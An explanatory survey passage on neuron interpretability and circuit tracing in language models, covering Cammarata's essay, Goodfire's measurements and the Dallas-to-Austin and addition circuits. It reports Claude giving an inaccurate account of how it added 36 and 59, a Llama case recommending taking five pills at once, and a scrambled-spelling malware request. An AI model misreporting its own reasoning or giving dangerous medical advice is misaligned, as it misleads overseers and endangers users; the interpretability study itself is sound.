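The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata mentions a Donald Trump neuron that activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a Titanic neuron that activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Errors in the tools can also lower the figure. One tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it used only the text before each activation, when the neuron was often activating because "boat" came next. Cammarata doesn't consider the exact percentage very important, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

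The word "clean" can mean that a model needs only a few of its neurons for any given token, that people can correctly describe what those neurons do, or, most ambitiously, that people understand the network well enough to explain its answers. These claims are easy to confuse, but none guarantees the next. A model could rely on only ten neurons per token, all of them unreadable. Similarly, someone who knew what every transistor in a phone does would still not know how its calendar works.

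### Why one neuron responds to several things

If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, the things that share a neuron need not be related, so knowing one would tell a researcher almost nothing about the others. Cammarata thinks that most of them are related because of how the neuron developed during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between the two letters and the phrase.

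Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, describes a longer chain of things that one neuron in an image model responds to. The chain starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and other round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli.

Such chains are easy to make up afterwards. Almost any two things can be linked in three or four steps, so a plausible story about a trained neuron is weak evidence. Observing the neuron during training gives much better evidence, and Cammarata has done some of this. He retrained the image network Inception v1 in its original design, picked out the least readable neurons he could find, and followed them through training. They expanded to related subjects rather than random ones.

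He also went back to the examples that had convinced him of the opposite, and he now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone traces the earlier reading to the way researchers used to study a neuron, which was to have a program generate the picture that activated it most strongly. Inception v1's training images included a great many cats and dogs, so the generated pictures showed whiskers and fur whether or not these were needed to activate it. With a method that stays closer to real images, Cammarata's team found that foxes' pointed faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat all activate the neuron's positive pole, while balls, wheels and round faces activate the negative one. The negative pole supports the new reading, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect round things to have the opposite effect.

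The other example mattered more for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a neuron for cars that fed into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in an arbitrary combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, such as the front of a car or the face of a dog. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

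Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in Inception v1's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. He trained versions with later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for different cars.

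Leiphone also reports a direct test of what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata cut an early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, which they should not have been if a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures. Each covered more than before. For example, one "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. An SAE's features were several times broader than the original neurons, although a tool for untangling neurons should produce narrower features.

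This is good evidence about curves, but curves are an easy case. Two curves at neighbouring angles are nearly the same, so merging their detectors loses little information. A language model that handles Korean, recipes and DNA sequences is more like the toy network that demonstrated superposition, which had to store features that occurred independently of each other. When features are not similar enough to merge, a network may handle them differently. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

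Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a language model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If nearly every neuron has its own function, the neurons' output vectors must overlap a great deal, and later parts of the network must work despite this overlap.

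### How many neurons a token needs

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published measurements meant to support the essay. The first concerned sparsity, the claim that few neurons matter at a time. In the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. For each token, this left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each block's chosen experts. The 320 change from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that most of the model's neurons could be permanently deleted.

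A 2.9% rise in loss is small. If the loss was 2 to begin with, it rose by 0.058, so the model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. But the test averages over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so the neurons that handle rare and difficult cases would hardly affect the result. Bushnaq had earlier warned about this problem with SAEs. He suggested that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits and see little change in its predictions, because the remaining 5% might be enough to get the most common cases roughly right.

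Goodfire's own paper contains a sign of this. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that their first selection of activations had damaged it. Double-negative activations presumably occur when a neuron's gate and "up" values are both negative, as in the "again" neuron. They tend to be small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will usually remove them.

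inneratom-ai then tested whether the result holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept Goodfire's limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within it. In Gemma 3, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. The share also fell with size in the three other families of dense models, which are models without experts. By this measure, larger models are sparser.

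The share was smaller in Gemma 3's largest model than in its smallest, but the absolute number was far larger, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
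| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which figure matters depends on the purpose. The share shows whether the strong activations account for most of the model's performance, and they evidently do. But anyone trying to explain one token has to deal with the number, and that task is about twenty times as large for the largest Gemma 3 as for the smallest.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the Goodfire result. Counting the always-active expert that the test had left intact in each block, the model was using about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. This is still a small minority, so the correction makes the claim weaker without overturning it.

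Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look more selective than they are. In these models, a component called the router decides which experts process each token. If it sends one expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert will look like a specialist in code, even if it would have responded to many other things. To test this, inneratom-ai took two such models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models came from how the tokens were sorted. It is uncertain whether this applies to the model that Goodfire tested, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it.

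Sparsity matters for describing neurons mainly because strong activations seem easier to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that they could describe these extreme activations most precisely. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, found diffuse and apparently random patterns in most of the model's 239,616 neurons, many of which were active on 10–25% of tokens. The neurons with the most influence on the next token had peaks almost twice as high relative to their usual variation, and were noticeably easier to interpret. However, the ranking by influence favoured neurons whose activation changed a lot between two similar prompts, which partly guaranteed the high peaks.

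### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire used research agents, language models that run experiments on a neuron and then describe what it does. A second model, the judge, had to predict the neuron's behaviour from that description. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 procedure, but the tests were demanding in different ways.

In the detection test, the judge had to say whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which makes the test easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the judge only has to tell passages about Colorado from passages about cookery or tax law, and the description "American states" would do nearly as well. Passages about Utah or Denver would have been a harder test. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that explanations with excellent scores failed on new sentences chosen to probe them.

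A 95% success rate also overstates how reliable the judge's positive answers would be in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 10,000 passages, it will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly, but it will also wrongly pick out 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of its positive answers will be correct.

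The simulation test was stricter. The team ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced the missing activations with ones that the judge had guessed, token by token, from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. A vague description would fail this test, because the guesses have to match how strongly the neuron fires as well as when, and they are scored by how well they restore the model's predictions. Correlation, the measure OpenAI used, can be high even when the guesses are wrong on the tokens that matter most.

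The 73% is easier to reach for two reasons. It applies when activations are high, which is when neurons are easiest to read, and it is a share of the loss that the best possible simulation could recover, rather than of all the loss that ablation adds. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could recover 0.08 of that. A score of 73% would then mean recovering about 0.058, or 58% of the total increase.

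In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write new text intended to activate the neurons. This text activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The result shows that the descriptions capture something the neurons respond to, since a description based only on an accidental feature of the sample texts would probably not produce record activations. But a neuron that also responds to something unrelated could pass the same test.

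Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons with more than one function by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. The appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

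Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted differently in *NeuronScope* and found more. They had language models list every plausible cue in the texts that most strongly activated a neuron, split the cues into their smallest parts, and group those parts by meaning. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five groups on average, and those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B had a little over two. A single neuron might have one group for causes and another for prepositions.

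These results don't directly contradict Goodfire's. A procedure that starts by collecting every plausible cue will tend to find several, and two groups of text with different meanings may reach a neuron by the same route and have the same effect. But the results show that whether a neuron has "one main job" depends partly on what counts as one job. The descriptions were also inexact. Even after several rounds of revision, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

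Both teams worked largely with ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, objects to relying on such text because researchers took up this work to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen yet. It asks for tests on nonsense, on jailbreaks, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The Colorado neuron would have difficulty meeting this standard, since anyone who can see that a text is about Colorado already knows most of what the neuron's activation would tell them.

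The evidence that people can describe neurons is good for strong activations on familiar text but limited otherwise. No outside group has yet checked the 90% figure, though inneratom-ai has announced a study that will.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

The descriptions so far mostly concern what makes a neuron fire. Later in November, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the output. They used this to answer three common objections to studying neurons.

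The first objection is the familiar one that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. One example is the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, whose inputs look like a mixture of computer security and theology. An existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John". But the neuron has one simple effect on the output, which is to promote "John", the name of both a password cracker and an evangelist.

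A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron cannot add "John" in one text and "Paris" in another. But the vector itself could mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that lists the words a vector tends to make the model say. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This answers the objection, but researchers in 2023 were asking a slightly different question. They wanted to look at an active neuron and know what the text was about. They can't tell from the "John" neuron whether they are looking at a hacking manual or a Bible commentary. This hardly matters for a neuron near the end of the network, since all that remains is to choose a word, and the word is "John" in both cases. It would matter more for a neuron in an early block, because later parts of the network might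 need information about which John it was. An explanation of why the neuron fired would also still have to account for its inputs.

The example also shows why the figures of autumn 2026 are hard to compare. The two Johns share only a name, so a researcher who sorted texts by subject would conclude that the neuron has two unrelated jobs, while one who looked at its output would see a single job. Cammarata's Titanic neuron raised the same difficulty, since it turned out to be responding to the upcoming word "boat". His 90%, Goodfire's modes and the 1% from Shone and Dunlap come from asking three different questions, so they support each other less than it may seem.

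Another objection is that different layers may represent the same concept in different ways. If they did, what someone learned about neurons in block 5 would be of little help in block 20. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes sense because every block adds to the same residual stream. The consistency also lets researchers compare neurons from distant layers without translating between them.

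The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they are, since you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But they found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a hypothetical example, "Paris" as the capital of France might depend on neurons for France, capital cities and French place names, with no single neuron storing the fact. A person could read such a group, though removing one neuron would change little.

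### A label for every neuron

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, rejects the idea that a network is no longer a mystery if most of its neurons have a readable job. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes his view that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

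Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, though they seem to contradict each other. One is about how many poles have a main job that a person can name, and the other is about how much of the model's working anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for measuring the latter, so the 0.01% is better read as a strong opinion than as a measurement. Cammarata does claim to mostly understand one network, his improved Inception v1, but for language models he claims only that parts are readable and that the outlook is better.

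Suppose every neuron in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had a perfect description that took ten seconds to read. Reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons it needs for a single token would take 33 days without breaks. The reader would then know what each neuron tends to do, but not which contributions decided the outcome, which cancelled out, or how one neuron's output led another to fire. They also wouldn't know why attention had carried some information forward and not the rest, because attention heads contain no neurons.

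Readable neurons are still useful, even if all this is true. Neurons are part of the model itself, whereas an SAE's features describe an approximation of the model's activations and leave unexplained whatever the approximation misses. Hardly anyone wants to explain everything that contributes to a token, either. The question about "has" and "have" concerns the difference between two words, and most of the 286,000 neurons probably affect both about equally. The neurons that favour one word over the other may be few enough to read. By January 2026, Arora and colleagues had found that such groups can be as small when built from neurons as when built from an SAE's features.

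## How do groups of neurons settle on one word?

A language model's choice of the next word depends on many of its parts together. Each candidate's logit is a sum of contributions, including those from attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. After "The secretary near the cars", "has" gets a higher logit than "have" because the contributions favouring "has" outweigh those favouring "have". To explain the choice, researchers have to find the contributions that made the difference and work out what caused them, a process they call circuit tracing. A circuit is a small set of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

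### Tracing a circuit step by step

The researchers first choose a number to explain. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A neuron that raises the logits of "has" and "have" equally leaves this difference unchanged, so it gets no credit.

It would be easy to divide this number among the neurons if the network only multiplied by fixed weights and added. But the attention proportions, the normalisation and SiLU all vary with the input. Arora and colleagues therefore run the model once on the sentence, record the values these parts take, and treat them as constants from then on. SiLU(z), for example, is z times a factor between 0 and 1. For the neuron in the worked example near the start, z was 3 and the factor was about 0.95. With the factor frozen, the neuron's formula becomes

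activation = 0.95 × (gate · x) × (up · x) = 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7

Suppose we want to know how much of the 5.7 comes from the first entry of x. That entry contributes 2 of the 3 in gate · x and 1 of the 2 in up · x. Because the activation depends on the product of these two results, crediting both in full would count it twice, so the method halves the credit. The first entry gets 0.95 × (2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 2, or about 3.3. The other two get 1.9 and 0.5, and the three add up to 5.7.

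Once contributions add up, every unit can get a score:

score = activation × gradient

The gradient is the amount by which the chosen number would change if the activation rose by one, counting every later route through the frozen network. In the worked example, each unit of activation added 0.3 to the logit for "has". If the neuron has no effect on "have", its score is 5.7 × 0.3, or 1.7. Researchers with a contrasting sentence use the difference in activation between the two sentences instead. If the neuron's activation is only 0.7 on "The secretaries near the cars", the difference is 5.7 − 0.7, or 5.0, and the score is 5.0 × 0.3, or 1.5.

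The scores are estimates, but they take little compute. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Ablating each activation separately would take 2.3 million runs for this five-token sentence.

The researchers keep the highest-scoring units and draw edges between them. To find the strength of an edge from neuron A to neuron B, they multiply A's activation by the rate at which B's activation changes as A's changes. If the product is 40% of B's activation and B's score is 1.7, they attribute 0.68 of the output difference to that edge.

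All of this describes a frozen network on particular inputs. In the last step, the researchers return to the original, unfrozen model and ablate or steer the units they found.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A good circuit should be enough to produce the behaviour, and the behaviour should disappear without it. Two scores measure this. Let m be the chosen output number, averaged over the test sentences:

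faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness score = [m(rest alone) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

"Circuit alone" means the researchers ablate every candidate unit outside the circuit, usually by setting it to its average. "Rest alone" means they ablate the circuit and leave the other units intact.

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact, and 1.2 with only the rest of the model intact. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.90, and the completeness score is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

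Both scores are needed because separate groups of neurons can do the same job. If two groups could each produce "has" unaided, either would have high faithfulness. But ablating one would change little, so the ablated group's completeness score would be close to 1. Even if a circuit has excellent scores on both measures, a different circuit might have done as well.

The scores also depend on what the ablation leaves in place. In a test of neurons, attention keeps running, and the averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. A faithful circuit for agreement therefore explains why the model gave "has" a higher probability than "have", but not why it predicted a verb.

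### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences for each of their four templates to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Earlier studies needed far more units, largely because of where they measured. In each MLP layer, a step called the down-projection combines the outputs of the 14,336 neurons into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated those 4,096 numbers as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured before the down-projection instead, their circuits became about a hundred times smaller.

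Suppose, for example, that one neuron matters for "has", and its output vector has entries of similar size in all 4,096 places. Before the down-projection, its contribution is a single number that a researcher can keep or remove. Afterwards, it is spread over 4,096 numbers, each of which also contains contributions from the other 14,335 neurons. To keep this one contribution, the researcher would have to keep most of the layer's output.

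Arora and colleagues suggest a more general reason. SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, which may push individual neurons toward distinct jobs during training. Nothing in the design does the same for single entries of the layer's output. The scores fit this explanation. They vary more among neurons than among output entries and include more extreme values, so a few neurons account for a large share of the total.

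Adding the frozen-network scoring made circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features, and the results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. This seems to conflict with *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first set every neuron below a threshold to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that this does not test the same tracing method with all the neurons left in.

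A larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shows roughly what neurons in different blocks contribute. At "secretaries" and "near", the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the middle blocks and carry information about whether the noun is singular or plural. One in block 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in late blocks and relate to the verb. One in block 29 is active before forms of "to be" in languages including English, Dutch and Italian.

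The existing automatic labels would have been a poor guide to this circuit. The label for the plural-noun neuron's positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories". Arora and colleagues saw the connection with plurals only when they read the texts that activated the neuron most strongly.

### Graphs built from transcoder features

Anthropic builds its attribution graphs in nearly the same way, but with transcoder features instead of neurons. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens, and error nodes. Its edges show how much each node contributed to later ones. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the weaker nodes and edges. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

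They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to all later ones, which shortens the chains of features in the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but if the real model passes "Copenhagen" along in stages, the graph doesn't show those stages.

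The features also reproduce the neurons' work imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features and still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The graph therefore includes error nodes, which stand for the difference between what an MLP layer added and what the features added in its place. With these nodes, all the numbers in the graph match the model's own on that prompt. But an error node has no incoming edges and no label, so a researcher who traces a contribution back to one cannot trace it any further.

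In the worst cases, error nodes hide everything of interest. When a user asked Claude for malware, writing the request in scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Graphs made of neurons have no error nodes.

Frozen attention limits both kinds of graph. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went there because the word before it was also "Aunt". (Ameisen and colleagues also report a "completeness score", but theirs measures how little of a graph depends on error nodes, so higher is better.)

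### From Dallas to Austin

The best-studied circuit completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would think of Texas and then of Austin. A model could also take these two steps, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They grouped the features in the graph by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated a group they called "say a capital", which raises the probability of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together led to "Austin". A path that bypassed the Texas features also contributed.

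After settling on their labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions about the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened too, but "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

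Lindsey and colleagues ran a more convincing test by replacing the middle step. They traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The swap should not have produced California's capital if Claude had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes worked only when the new features were activated more strongly.

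### The same steps in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of features. They asked it "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and sought to explain the sum of its five highest logits. Unlike the difference between two words' logits, this sum captures the effect of neurons that raise several likely answers at once, as a "say a capital" neuron would.

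They removed by hand twelve neurons that were active on every task, then kept every remaining neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, and those 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

| Group | Neurons | Blocks (numbered 0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
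| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The order of the blocks broadly fits the proposed steps, with the Dallas neurons early and the "say Austin" neurons at the very end. But the names describe only what the neurons do for this question. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

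The team steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. The experiment can't show why "state" was the exception. Other neurons may also carry the information about states, or the model may not need it, since "capital" and "Dallas" already point to Austin.

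One neuron in block 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its automatic description was about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 of their questions about capitals. In most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". It is surprising that a single neuron could determine whether the model took the final step from a state to its capital, because facts usually depend on many neurons.

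Two teams found the same steps in different models, using different units, which is good evidence for those steps. But the two findings are not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues knew the six groups from the earlier study when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. The other 234 could include parts of the mechanism that do not fit these steps. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons.

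### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Three months later, the same four researchers presented *ADAG*, a system that does both automatically (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, it gives each neuron in a circuit two lists of numbers. One shows how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely next token. ADAG groups neurons that are similar on both lists. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" therefore end up in different groups if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

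These lists can reveal information that is missing from the words around a neuron's strongest activation. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back.

As in OpenAI's 2023 project, one language model then writes the descriptions and another tests them by predicting the numbers. On eight groups the researchers assembled by hand, predictions based on an expert's descriptions correlated with the real numbers at 0.78 for the prompt's tokens and 0.65 for the output, while those based on the first model's descriptions reached 0.77 and 0.81. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the team used the best of the model's twenty attempts, chosen by the same score.

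ADAG sorted the neurons from all 50 questions about capitals into 64 groups, a number the researchers set. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% for the Dallas question. Ablating most groups had little effect, but ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the neighbouring state. Ablating a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. So the main steps appear even when no person selects the neurons, though Arora and colleagues already knew what to expect on this task.

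They also tried a case whose mechanism was unknown. A user in a hurry calls the model's advice "ridiculous" and says they have five pills left over, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. ADAG found a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and seem to steer the reply towards safety. Ablating them raised the harmful share to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies became incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to "ridiculous", raised the harmful share to 90%. The user's complaint evidently helped to produce the dangerous advice, which would be hard to guess from the medical content of the prompt.

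### Adding 36 and 59

In the Dallas circuit, one step leads to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers differently, with several calculations running side by side. Ameisen and colleagues traced it on "36+59=" and found one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. (The size path has a coarser and a finer branch.)

On the rough path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The next closest candidate, 85, is more than twice as far from 92, so the rough path can be off by several units without causing a mistake.

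The last-digit path includes a step that amounts to a memorised addition table, with one feature for 6 and 9, another for 9 and 9, and so on. The model needs this step because a single feature that read both numbers directly could not detect a sum of 5 without also responding to wrong sums. Such a feature would add a contribution from each number and become active if the total passed a cut-off. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 would together equal its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four contributions are involved. If it were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it would therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

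Interventions supported the claim that the paths are separate. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9+9. The team cautions against reading too much into this, because suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, while 6+6 would give a last digit of 2. Suppressing the low-precision features disrupted the rough path but did not affect the last-digit path.

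Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Claude learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and nothing in its training ensures that the description matches the method it uses.

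### Many partial rules

The two paths are made of many small parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and three other models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules rather than a single procedure. One neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are the same. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly promote 158, and together they make it the top answer.

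For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to give high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since a rule only had to fit more than 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, and the researchers had defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

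Their ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. If several rules support each answer, one would expect removing one rule to lower accuracy only partway.

Arora and colleagues later found related neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B when they traced 10,000 additions. For each possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron's score distinguished sums ending in that digit from the rest very well. They also found one neuron that tracks whether the sum is odd and another that tracks whether it is divisible by 5, but none for remainders after division by 3 or 7. This fits base ten, where a number's last digit reveals the first two properties but not the others. The neurons for the tens digit had less clear roles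 and may track the approximate size of the sum instead. Most automatic labels did not describe these roles. For example, the label for a neuron that marks sums ending in 7 was about years in texts on US presidents.

In a tidier case, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in block 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses both to add numbers and to work out what month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February in later blocks, rather than moving six places around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the internal result from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never named a month.

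The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which tracks the sum in a cycle of a different length. A cycle of two shows whether the sum is odd or even, a cycle of five shows its remainder after division by 5, and a cycle of ten shows its last digit. Longer cycles of up to 100 narrow down its size. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by shifting the sum's position in these cycles, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer.

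The two accounts overlap, although a set of dials sounds more like an algorithm than a bag of rules does. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 7 follows a partial rule and also detects one position on the ten-position dial. The studies may also be describing different stages. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are all in block 19 or later, so they could be taking a sum that block 18 has already computed and translating it into a token. Some components fit only the rule-based account, such as features in Claude for numbers that begin with 95, which Ameisen and colleagues say the dials can't describe.

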